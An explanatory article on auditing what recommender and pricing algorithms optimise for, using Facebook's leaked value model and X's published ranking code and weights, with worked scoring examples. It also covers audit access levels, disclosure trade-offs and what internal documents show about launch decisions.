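# Auditing what an algorithm optimises for: the goals, training data and human judgements inside ranking, pricing and classification systems

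## What does it mean for an algorithm to optimise for something?

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an automated system, usually by someone who had no part in building it. Many audits check whether a system is accurate, secure or fair between groups. A smaller body of work examines which quantity the system maximises or minimises, who chose that quantity, and whose data and judgements went into the calculation. These questions apply wherever software ranks posts, sets prices, or scores patients and job applicants, because somebody had to turn a loose aim ("show people what matters to them", "find the sickest patients") into something a computer can calculate.

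Engineers call the computable version of a goal an objective function, which is the quantity they build a system to make as large or as small as possible. A textbook problem has one objective function, but a working product is messier. An outsider could identify the goal of a social media feed in at least six different places, and those six may not agree.

### Six layers of one news feed

Facebook's feed is a good example because the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal documents about it. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, used those documents and Facebook's public descriptions to reconstruct how the feed worked after a 2018 redesign.

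The outermost layer is the stated purpose. Meta, Facebook's parent company, tells users that ranking helps them see the content "most valuable to them". It gave a more specific aim for the 2018 redesign, which was to show fewer posts from media outlets and brands and more from friends and family.

Engineers can't train a model directly on what is "valuable", so they pick target variables (also called labels), the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. Facebook's were interactions, such as whether a person liked, commented on or reshared a post. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, and the industry calls such behaviour engagement.

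Training then minimises the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions fall from what users did. The loss depends only on accuracy, so correctly predicting a furious comment lowers it as much as correctly predicting a kind one. Accurate predictions also do not guarantee satisfied users. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes an economic model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto in which a streaming service predicts people's choices very well but satisfies them less over time, because repeated exposure changes their tastes.

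Next, a formula called the value model combines the predictions into a single score, which the feed uses to sort posts. Facebook's formula multiplied each predicted interaction by a weight that staff had set by hand, added up the results, and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster. In the 2018 version, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Narayanan thinks the closeness adjustment was a deliberate move away from maximising engagement, because a model without it would already have learned whose posts each user responds to.

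Rules and filters then alter the order. In early 2021 Facebook used survey answers to train models that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world", intending to place the bad ones lower in the feed. The first successful version suppressed objectionable posts, but it also led people to open the app less often. This affected the last layer, the metrics a company uses to judge its teams' work. Facebook deployed a weaker version.

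So the stated purpose and the surveyed users both favoured the strong demotion, and a count of app openings settled what went live. An auditor who had read only the value model would have found every weight and missed the number that had the last word. (One episode doesn't show that app openings always win at Facebook. It does show that they can.)

Metrics also have a time horizon. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term and lowered it over a year. A team that runs two-week tests and a team that runs one-year tests are pursuing different goals, even if both call their metric "engagement".

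### From millions of posts to one screen

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced together the software side from company blog posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaks. They found much the same pipeline at all the major platforms that have disclosed anything.

Automated moderation usually comes first. It removes items that break the platform's rules, or flags them for demotion later, and people have already decided what counts as a breach. Candidate generation then cuts the pool from potentially millions of items to about 500. Where users follow accounts, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts. Elsewhere, a small model that needs little compute does a rough version of the full ranking. People choose which sources are eligible and how rough the filtering can be. These choices can matter more than any ranking weight, because a post dropped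 at this stage never receives a full score.

People choose which behaviours the ranking stage predicts and how it combines the predictions into a score. Sorting by score alone can fill a screen with posts about the same outrage, so a re-ranking stage adjusts the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author. YouTube has experimented with capping how many similar videos can appear in a given stretch, which required someone to define "similar" and choose the cap. Finally, the platform may insert advertisements, which a separate recommender selects using its own criteria. People also decide how many advertisements to show and where to place them.

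### Forecasts and value judgements

At the centre of the ranking stage is a sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, or for short S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that this user will respond to this item in way k (like it, comment on it, hide it), and wₖ is the ranking weight on that response. Facebook published a formula of this form, which Social Media Today reproduced.

pₖ is a forecast that anyone with the logs can check. Of all the posts to which the model assigned a 10% chance of a comment, about one in ten should have received one. wₖ, by contrast, is a value judgement, because no log of user behaviour can show that a comment is worth fifteen likes.

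In an invented example, one post has a predicted 20% chance of a like and 1% chance of a comment, while a second has a 5% chance of a like and 4% chance of a comment. If likes and comments both carry a weight of 1, the first post scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.09. If the comment weight rises to 15 and the predictions stay the same, the first scores 0.35 and the second scores 0.65. The second post ranks higher once the comment weight passes 5.

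In practice, the line between the two is slightly less clear. People choose which behaviours the system forecasts, and any behaviour they leave out effectively has a weight of zero. They choose partly for convenience. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data.

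People don't set every weight directly. Thorburn and colleagues report that Facebook personalises its weights to each user, and they cite Google and LinkedIn for methods in which software picks the weights that maximise one overriding metric, such as retention (whether users keep coming back). Whoever chooses that metric still makes a value judgement.

The sum can also include terms that do not measure engagement. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes one method, in which a model predicts how a user would answer a survey question and the predicted answer enters the formula with its own weight. An example in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) illustrates why this can help. A person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably separate the three. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels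 RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company asked viewers of Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matched their interests. It found that its earlier rules of thumb had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that slightly more than half of what they marked as a true interest was not one.

Shops can use similar arithmetic. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, consider a marketplace that scores each offer as

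s = v − α × price

where v is the offer's estimated worth to the buyer. At α = 1 the rule ranks by what the buyer gains after paying; at α = 0 price drops out altogether. Now suppose that the platform puts a share λ of its concern on buyers' gains and the remaining 1 − λ on sellers' profits, and that all sellers have the same costs. Then α = 2 − 1/λ. Full concern for buyers gives α = 1, and equal concern gives α = 0. Carry the algebra below one half and α turns negative, which moves dearer offers up the list. A single coefficient holds the platform's whole division of the gains between the two sides.

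### Objectives and effects

An auditor who finds that a feed is full of anger usually can't conclude from this that somebody built it to spread anger.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked timeline, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second list provided a baseline set by the user's own choice of accounts rather than by engagement ranking. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Tweets from the ranked timeline expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24).

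Yet Twitter's ranking at about that time was based on ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Anger was not one of them. The algorithm probably favoured angry tweets because they attract replies and retweets, as earlier studies had suggested. Users did not prefer the political tweets that it selected. When the researchers rebuilt the timeline from the tweets that people said they valued, anger and hostility fell, but the new list may have had a side effect of leaning further towards views the reader already held.

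Advertisements for earwax and toenail-fungus remedies are a cruder case. A system that maximises clicks does not record the disgust of people who don't click. Narayanan points out that hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so the system counts a revolting one as a success if even 0.1% of people click on it out of morbid curiosity.

A company accused of designing for outrage can fairly reply that outrage was a side effect, not the goal. That defence is weaker if its staff knew about the effect. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the weight on reshares to 1.5. Had it kept the old weight, the misinformation would still have been a side effect, but one the company had chosen to tolerate. To tell an unforeseen effect from a tolerated one, an auditor needs evidence of who knew what and when, which screenshots won't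 provide.

### Fifteen departures from independent advice

Engagement is only one of the goals a platform might have. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, September 2026), a legal and economic paper, starts from a benchmark of independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend. It contrasts this benchmark with fifteen other objectives that may guide a platform's recommendations. Six aim to capture value immediately, five aim to create value for the future, and four concern influence, welfare and integrity.

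"Own-offer monetisation", in which a platform steers users to its own products, is the familiar one. *Explaining self-preferencing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Union has fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search. "Preference learning" is less obvious. A platform may show somebody a video partly to find out whether they like that sort of thing, as TikTok is known for doing. "Preserving the gateway" means trying to remain the route by which sellers reach customers. The authors' October paper gives the example of platforms that penalise sellers for offering better terms elsewhere. The list also includes platform safety and the public interest, so a departure from independent advice does not always wrong the user.

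The list is hard to apply because several objectives can produce the same ranking. A shop may place its own kettle first because that earns it more profit or because its kettle is the best. Franck and Peitz warn that differences in ranking do not by themselves reveal the mechanism behind them. They also warn that sellers change their prices and terms in response to the ranking rule, which can reverse the sign of the rule's estimated effect on welfare. *The Limits of Recommender Systems* (Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical example. In a model where sellers set prices after the platform has committed to a rule, industry profit is highest under rules that reward quality and ignore price, even though such rules appear to serve only the buyer.

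### What an auditor can get to see

How much of this an auditor can untangle depends on what the company opens up. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access: the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output.
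- White-box access: the auditor has the whole trained model, including its learned parameters, and may retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets the material around the model, including source code, training data, documentation, the results of internal tests and help from the developer's staff.

Usage of "white-box" varies, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) applies the term to source code. Casper and colleagues classify source code differently, which is instructive because someone could have a perfect copy of a model and still not know why its makers trained it on comments.

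They give several reasons not to rely on outputs alone. A system has too many possible inputs to try, so auditors test the ones they think are relevant, and their findings depend on those guesses. Outputs also reflect the combined effect of all the components. Applied to a feed, this means that an auditor who never sees a certain post cannot tell whether a filter removed it, candidate generation dropped it or the value model scored it low. A developer who knows the tests can fix the behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations that auditors build from inputs and outputs also often identify the wrong cause. Documents and staff can fill some of these gaps by showing why developers preferred one design to another and what they did when their own tests found a problem.

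Google argued the opposite in 2021 while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* offers a better defence of output testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves in practice. The two papers can be reconciled, since a memo can record what a team meant to build, but only outputs show what reached people.

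Much of the evidence in Casper and colleagues concerns language and image models, where the worry is that testers will fail to trigger a dangerous behaviour. For ranking systems, the case for giving auditors documents looks, if anything, stronger, because half of the central formula is a value judgement and somebody may have written down the reason for it. Code is sometimes public. X, formerly Twitter, published the ranking and filtering code for its "For You" feed in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. But code and models go out of date. *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description that Meta updated in June 2026, lists multiple models working together, with input signals that change frequently. Even an auditor with every kind of access could therefore describe the system only as it stood on a particular day.

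## What do published ranking code and weights reveal?

Auditors seldom get to read the code of a live ranking system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had inspected source code, and that one looked at news apps. X is the main exception. It has published code for its "For You" feed in instalments since March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and outsiders can do much more with some instalments than with others.

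### March 2023: a formula kept outside the code

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October, said the release would let anyone interested determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

Code alone was never going to allow that. It covers fetching, training and sorting, but the forecasts come from models that have learned from users' past behaviour, and Twitter kept back both the models and the data. The company's announcement, which *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes, gave users' safety and privacy as the reason for withholding "training data or model weights". (Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, not the ranking weights.)

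Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the same problem would limit code transparency on any social media platform. He argued that data matter more than code because two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

Narayanan thought the value model, with its ranking weights, was the most important disclosure. Twitter adjusted these weights too often to keep them in the code, so it had to publish them separately, and it had already changed the file once by the time Narayanan wrote. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the replacement values: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet (now a repost), 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and −369 for a report.

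Sources disagree about how much a reply was worth, probably because the file changed. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, valued a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to at 75 retweets. Bekavac and Mayer, citing Messing's own blog, give 27 likes and 150 likes. In the replacement file, a reply was worth 13.5 retweets or 27 likes (13.5 ÷ 0.5), so "27 likes" is correct for that file. Messing's numbers would fit an earlier file with a reply weight of 27 and the other weights unchanged.

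Other early readings were wrong. Some users said Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine, but Messing traced the relevant label to Spaces, the company's live audio product. Others claimed to have found ranking parameters, but these only helped to fetch candidate tweets.

The code also recorded whether a tweet's author was Elon Musk or was on a list of prominent Democrats or Republicans. Twitter's platform for experiments used these labels to measure how a change affected those accounts, and Messing found nothing that used them to rank tweets. Twitter then deleted the code. However, a statistic can shape a feed even if it doesn't appear in the value model. If staff consulted these numbers before launching a feature, the numbers had the same kind of influence as the count of app openings that led Facebook to reject the stronger demotion.

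The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't. Narayanan called it completely incorrect to infer that subscribers got two to four times the audience. A higher score puts a post in front of more people, whose reactions then alter later predictions, so the gain in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold. Only Twitter could have measured the gain, and it would have needed to run an experiment.

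### Grok moves in

The next big update to the repository, in September 2025, added 65,319 lines in a single batch. According to Bekavac and Mayer, it brought Grok, X's large language model, into moderation, labelling and ranking. The update named thirty ranking weights but set each to 0.0, a placeholder that the live system replaces when it runs. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, by ernests, reproduces the entry for a reply that the post's author engages with, which may take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. An auditor could therefore tell that X predicted such replies, but not whether it rewarded or punished them.

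In January 2026 X released its ranking code again, in a new repository. The accompanying description, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, says that a Grok-based transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) ranks all posts. X again left out the numerical weights. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Musk promised a new release every four weeks.

A commentary in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argued that Musk no longer needed to tell programmers to write a worldview into the algorithm, since the AI had learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The worry is reasonable, but outsiders couldn't use the release to confirm or refute it. The release lacked both the trained model and the ranking weights, so they could check neither the predictions (pₖ) nor the weights (wₖ) in S = Σ wₖpₖ. The problem already existed in 2023,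 when the ranker was also a neural network that had learned from engagement. With Grok, more of the surrounding system, such as spam labelling, moved from readable rules into a model.

The next large update to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* came nearly four months later, on 15 May, and announced a pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end. The weights were still missing, but helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* points out, from the list of predicted behaviours, that X predicts three kinds of sharing separately (the general share button, a direct message and a copied link), which lets it reward one without rewarding the others.

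### August 2026: working weights

On 13 August 2026, X published its working ranking weights and the code that filters posts, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). X also announced a tool to let users see whether its ranking systems had affected their account or posts, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

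| Predicted behaviour | Weight in 2023 (replacement file) | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Share by copied link | none | 20 |
| Each second spent viewing the post | none | 0.004 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The lower reply weight fits a remark by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Bier confirmed that X had once set the algorithm to favour replies and said that this was "no longer true". (A reply still carries ten times the weight of a like, so "favour" is doing some work there.)

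In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter apparently did not predict whether people would pause on a tweet while scrolling, since people pause on trashy content that they would never choose to share. By August 2026 the formula included predicted viewing time, with a small weight. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Outsiders can now track changes to that part of the objective function, which they could not do while every weight was listed as 0.0.

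The published weights keep changing. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of Claude, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 after 24 November. Mick concludes that the response now hurts a post more, but that depends on which other weight it is compared with. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would leave the order of the sums unchanged, so only the ratios between them matter. Mick also reports that the like weight had reached 0.708, which means the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79. The weight on copied links stayed at 20, so the penalty rose from about 2.2 copied links to 2.8. The changes therefore slightly helped posts that rely on likes and slightly hurt those that rely on copied links.

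### Two posts, two sets of weights

Suppose that two posts are competing for one place in one person's feed, and that the model has made these (invented) predictions about how that person will respond:

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Copied link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0005 |

Post A might be a handy recipe and post B an opinion about parking. Under the 2023 weights, the scores are

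A = 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.004 = 0.114

B = 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.005 + 13.5 × 0.015 = 0.2275

and the parking argument wins easily. Under the weights of August 2026, they are

A = 0.05 + 0.01 + 5 × 0.004 + 20 × 0.003 = 0.14

B = 0.02 + 0.005 + 5 × 0.015 + 20 × 0.0005 = 0.11

and the recipe wins. It takes both changes of weight to produce the reversal. If X had only cut the reply weight, B would still have won by 0.10 to 0.08. If it had only added the copied-link weight, B would have won by 0.2375 to 0.174.

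X also adjusts the sum to produce the final score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the August code with AI, describes several of these adjustments. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account it comes from. If the recipe comes from a stranger and the parking post is an original by someone the viewer follows, A drops to 0.105 and loses to B. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If both posts met that condition, B would win by 0.335 to 0.20. So the claim that "X now prefers shares to replies" is true only for some pairs of accounts.

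Further steps lower the scores of repeated posts by one author (the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%) and lift an occasional post from a small account towards around fifteenth place. The system then adds advertisements. The default method sorts ordinary posts by whether brands can safely appear beside them, and may reorder them so that each advertisement has suitable posts next to it. Advertisers' preferences therefore affect the feed at a stage where none of the published engagement weights apply.

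### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

After the August release, people shared the claim that a single report cancels out 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5.

The formula uses predictions about what one particular viewer will do, not counts of likes or reports. A viewer can like a post only once, so a predicted like can add at most 0.5, and 468 likes can't enter the sum. A predicted report would subtract the full 234 only if the model put the probability of this viewer reporting the post at 100%.

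The predicted probability of a report is normally tiny. If it is 1 in 100,000, the report term subtracts 0.00234 from the score, less than a twentieth of what the recipe gains from likes. But a small increase can still change which post ranks higher. Under the August weights, the recipe led the parking post by 0.03, and raising the recipe's report probability by about 1 in 7,800 would erase that lead.

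Rarity also partly explains why the weights look so lopsided. According to Twitter's documentation, as quoted by ernests, engineers first set the weights so that each term contributed almost equally on average, then tuned them for the platform's metrics. Equal contributions require a large weight wherever the typical probability is small. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds a similar explanation in the 2026 code. A ranking weight therefore combines a value judgement with a correction for how rare the behaviour is. X could weight a copied link at 20 because it values copied links, or mostly because people rarely copy them. An outsider would need the average predictions to separate the two.

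The same blog post notes that if a hundred hostile users coordinate to report a post, they do not each subtract 234 from its score. Their reports may still do harm, because they could influence later training or trigger moderation outside the formula.

### Following the code backwards

Reading a value model is easier than deciding which of the surrounding code to read. The older X repository, begun in 2023, has roughly 615,000 lines of code, so Bekavac and Mayer needed a rule for choosing what to read. Their method, the backwards walk, starts from the code that assembles the finished timeline and traces every decision back to whatever produced it.

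They first listed the components that X's own staff and help pages described as live or recently changed. These statements told them where to look, and they accepted nothing as a finding until they had verified it in the code. Before classifying a component they ran a reachability check, which asks whether the pipeline that serves the feed ever calls it. Then they traced each signal until it either resolved inside the repository or disappeared into something X had not released. Every component went into one of four tiers:

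- Fully inspectable: the logic and its numbers are both present. A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours is an example.
- Parameter-dependent: the logic is present, but the live system may replace the numbers.
- Interface only: the code sends a request to an outside service or model and receives an answer, with no sign of how the service arrived at it.
- Opaque: only a name is present, such as that of the table listing "evergreen" posts, to which X may give extra routes into people's feeds.

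A worked example shows how the tiers combine. It follows one reply, written by a paying subscriber and scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that person. About 35 sources can supply such posts, and parameters decide which of them run. The 48-hour rule is readable in the code. An external model called Navi then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the code combines these predictions using weights whose values are unknown. Next, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. This leaves 56.25% of the score if the live system uses the defaults. Finally, if someone has switched them on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An auditor can read how the code treats a post labelled "spam" but not how Grok assigns that label.

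The walk ended in 13 dead-ends, where running code depends on something the repository lacks. The missing items include two ranking models, the production values of the 30 ranking weights, the switches that turn whole components on or off, and the prompts and label definitions behind Grok's judgements. Together, they make up most of the factors that determine what each user sees.

Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to parameters that the repository no longer defines. The reachability check showed that all of them are in leftover code from 2023 that the newer pipeline never calls. Without the check, they would have been counted as 36 more gaps. Some would have attracted news coverage, because they concern filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. Messing had noticed in 2023 that Twitter appeared to remove competitors' links. Anyone who found the same filter in the 2025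 code and repeated the claim would have been describing a filter that, as far as the release shows, never runs.

X's 2023 ranking code used fixed multipliers to boost posts by paying subscribers. Those multipliers are now gone or unreachable, but the author's subscription status is still an input to the ranking model. It may raise scores, lower them or have very little effect. An auditor with access to the model could find out by scoring matched posts with the status switched on and off.

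When Grok's labelling is on, one of the labels marks a post's political leaning as left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, this label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the release includes a logging function, off by default, that counts how many posts of each leaning a viewer received. It is impossible to tell from the code whether other systems use those counts.

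All of this describes the released code rather than the live service. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the older repository has had two substantive updates since its first release.

### Which gaps are left

Bekavac and Mayer published in November 2026, but they audited the older repository, partly because X's help pages still refer to it. The newer repository has since filled some of the 13 gaps they found. It includes the ranking weights, much of the filter code and a configuration that shows many of the switches. It is still incomplete, because Mick could not find the last switch controlling a new penalty in November and had to guess that it was on.

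*What's missing*, an anonymous set of notes on the August release, lists larger omissions. X published the architecture of Phoenix, its current ranking model, without the live version's learned parameters. It withheld some rule files and the prompts for Grox, its system for labelling posts with Grok, and it replaced several severity cutoffs with the dummy value 9.99. The training data are also missing. Outsiders now know w in the formula but still cannot compute p for a real user and post.

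Publishing the Grok prompts would not be enough to show an auditor why a post vanished. Bekavac and Mayer point out that a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. X labels each post once and stores the answer, so the auditor would also need the stored label.

The published code may not be the code that runs. Messing saw no sign in 2023 that anything in the repository was fake, but that is weak evidence. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it. Such a check would be more useful than publishing more code. Until outsiders can carry one out, they depend on X's word and on studies of what the feed delivers, like the one in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

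### Can a like stand in for a reply?

Published code also lets researchers ask what would happen if a platform built its value model differently. Li and Gao (2026) argue in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that X's formula would be a problem with any weights, because it adds its terms together.

Because the score is a weighted sum, a high value on one term can make up for a low value on another. Under the 2023 weights, raising the like probability by 0.27 has the same effect on the score as raising the reply probability by 0.01. The 2026 weights reduce the ratio of the reply weight to the like weight from 27 to 10, but likes can still make up for missing replies. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. They class likes and reposts as fast reactions, because these take one click and often no reading, and replies and quotations as slow ones, because these require reading and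 writing. A post can therefore rise in the feed on fast reactions alone.

They argue that this favours unreliable sources. In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, they compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility websites and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones.

To test the idea, they rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulated network of users, calibrated the simulation against the election posts and tried different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. The gap did narrow when they added a gate that scales down a post's score unless its predicted slow engagement passes a threshold. In the example above, replies contribute only 0.02 to the recipe's score under the August weights and 0.075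 to the parking post's. With a threshold of 0.05 and a penalty proportional to the shortfall (both invented here), the recipe keeps two fifths of its 0.14, or 0.056, and falls behind the parking post.

Li and Gao report that the gate did not reduce engagement and that this result held across 46 robustness checks. But the users were simulated, and the checks all vary the same kind of simulation. Real people might react differently to a changed feed, and real authors certainly would. Li and Gao also judge a post by the website it links to, so a true story from a poor source counts as low-credibility.

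The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that replies are thoughtful. Many replies are insults written in seconds, and replies probably helped to push up the angry tweets that Milli and colleagues measured. A gate based on replies would let the parking argument through and hold back the recipe, as it just did. The point about addition still holds, because a platform could base the gate on a better signal, perhaps a survey answer, though such a signal is hard to find.

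### Does publishing weights invite manipulation?

Platforms can object to disclosure on the grounds that if people know what the formula rewards, they will fake it. *Choosing the Right Weights*, a theoretical paper by Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), allows a more exact test of this objection than it usually gets. The paper proposes three criteria for deciding how much weight a behaviour should carry. Value-faithfulness is how well the behaviour indicates that the user values the content. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for content producers to manipulate the behaviour. Noisiness is how much error there is in predicting the behaviour.

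In their model, putting more weight on faithful behaviours helps users if those behaviours are also easy to predict, and helps producers as a group if they are also hard to manipulate. Because the model assumes that producers respond to the weights, it is a theory of how to choose weights that still work when people know about them.

Likes are common, which should make them relatively easy to predict, but authors can easily get them by writing "like if you agree". A small weight therefore seems right. Copied links are rarer and so probably harder to predict. Copying a link to send to a friend is a decent sign of value, though people also copy links to mock them. How far a weight of 20 invites abuse depends on how easily an author can get people to copy a link for no good reason. Replies do poorly on faithfulness, for the same reason that Li and Gao's gate failed in the parking example. Reports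 may be faithful when they are sincere, but they are rare and an organised group can produce them on demand. These are untested judgements, which X could replace with measurements from its own data.

The objection to publishing the weights is therefore partly an objection to the weights themselves. If a platform rewards a behaviour that reliably indicates value and is hard to fake, authors who chase the reward have to make things that people value. If publication would ruin the feed, the platform is probably relying on a behaviour that is easy to fake, and professional promoters have a strong incentive to discover that by trial and error even if the weights stay secret.

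The objection still has some force, because no behaviour is perfectly robust and publication does save manipulators time. Mick's thread is itself a guide to what the algorithm rewards. It also reports that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's own description, predicted replies to a post with the reply label do not count towards that post's rank. The code also mentions a check for "copy link bait". X evidently considers bait a problem worth engineering time. It is unknown whether publishing the weights made the problem worse, since people were fishing for likes and replies long before August, and in 2023 Narayanan judged that it was too early to tell. Narayanan also thought that the risk was no argument against transparency in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and design against it, though that is harder after dismissing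 as many engineers as Twitter had.

The objection is much stronger for detection thresholds. A spammer who learns that a filter acts at a score of 0.8 can aim for 0.79, while honest users gain little from knowing the number. Messing worried in 2023 that labels such as "HighCryptospamScore" might already give scammers hints, and Bekavac and Mayer accept that full disclosure of safety thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them. Users gain more from seeing ranking weights, because they can learn what the platform has decided to reward on their behalf. X made roughly this distinction in August 2026, when it published the weights but blanked out several of the cutoffs.

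## What do internal documents reveal about the goals set for a system?

X published weights that count a copied link as forty likes, without explaining why it chose forty. Companies record such reasons in memos, launch notes, slides and emails, which become public when an employee leaks them or a lawsuit forces a company to hand them over. An auditor can learn from them which metric a team had to raise, what conditions a change had to meet before launch, and which changes managers rejected. Code contains very little of this, and usually no trace of rejected proposals.

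Internal documents can also show that a reading of the code is wrong. Facebook used to halve the ranking scores of posts that its systems judged harmful, and an auditor who found that rule would reasonably assume that it pushed those posts down. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, describes leaked documents in which a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, which was enough to reach the top of a feed even after being halved.

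### Launch decisions as prices

Platforms usually try a change on some users, compare those users with the rest (an A/B test), and decide whether to launch it. Few changes improve every metric, so the decision often means accepting a decline in one to improve another.

Take a video service, with invented numbers. A change adds 1% to viewing time and costs 0.5% in reported satisfaction. Suppose that managers judge changes by

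V = ΔT + r × ΔS

where ΔT is the percentage change in viewing time, ΔS is the percentage change in satisfaction, and r is the price of satisfaction: how many per cent of viewing time they would give up to gain 1% of it. They launch a change if V is positive. Here V = 1 − 0.5r, so if they launch, r must be below 2. That is only a ceiling. The managers might value satisfaction at 1.9 or at nothing.

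Suppose the same managers refuse a second change, which raises viewing time by 1% and lowers satisfaction by 0.8% (also invented figures). Then 1 − 0.8r must be negative, so r is above 1.25. From the two decisions together, the auditor can place r between 1.25 and 2. Auditors have good reason to want the internal documents because refusals are as informative as launches.

The method assumes that the managers had no other metric in mind and believed their test results. It also has to use the figures they had when they made the decision, because better estimates made later don't show what trade-off they thought they were making. Some firms don't trade one metric against another at a constant rate. Under a rule such as "no launch if satisfaction falls by more than 0.3%", smaller losses don't count against a launch, and no gain in viewing time can justify a loss above the limit.

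### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than they used to. That December, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company quickly came up with a plan to rank the feed by a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article, used internal documents to compare Facebook's public and private reasons for changing its product managers' goal. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that product managers would stop aiming to help people find relevant content and start aiming to help them interact with friends and family. He cited research on well-being and said that time spent on Facebook would probably fall. In memos and training videos, staff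 gave a second reason, which was that engagement was declining and they feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The announcement emphasised the first reason, but the two are compatible. As one employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

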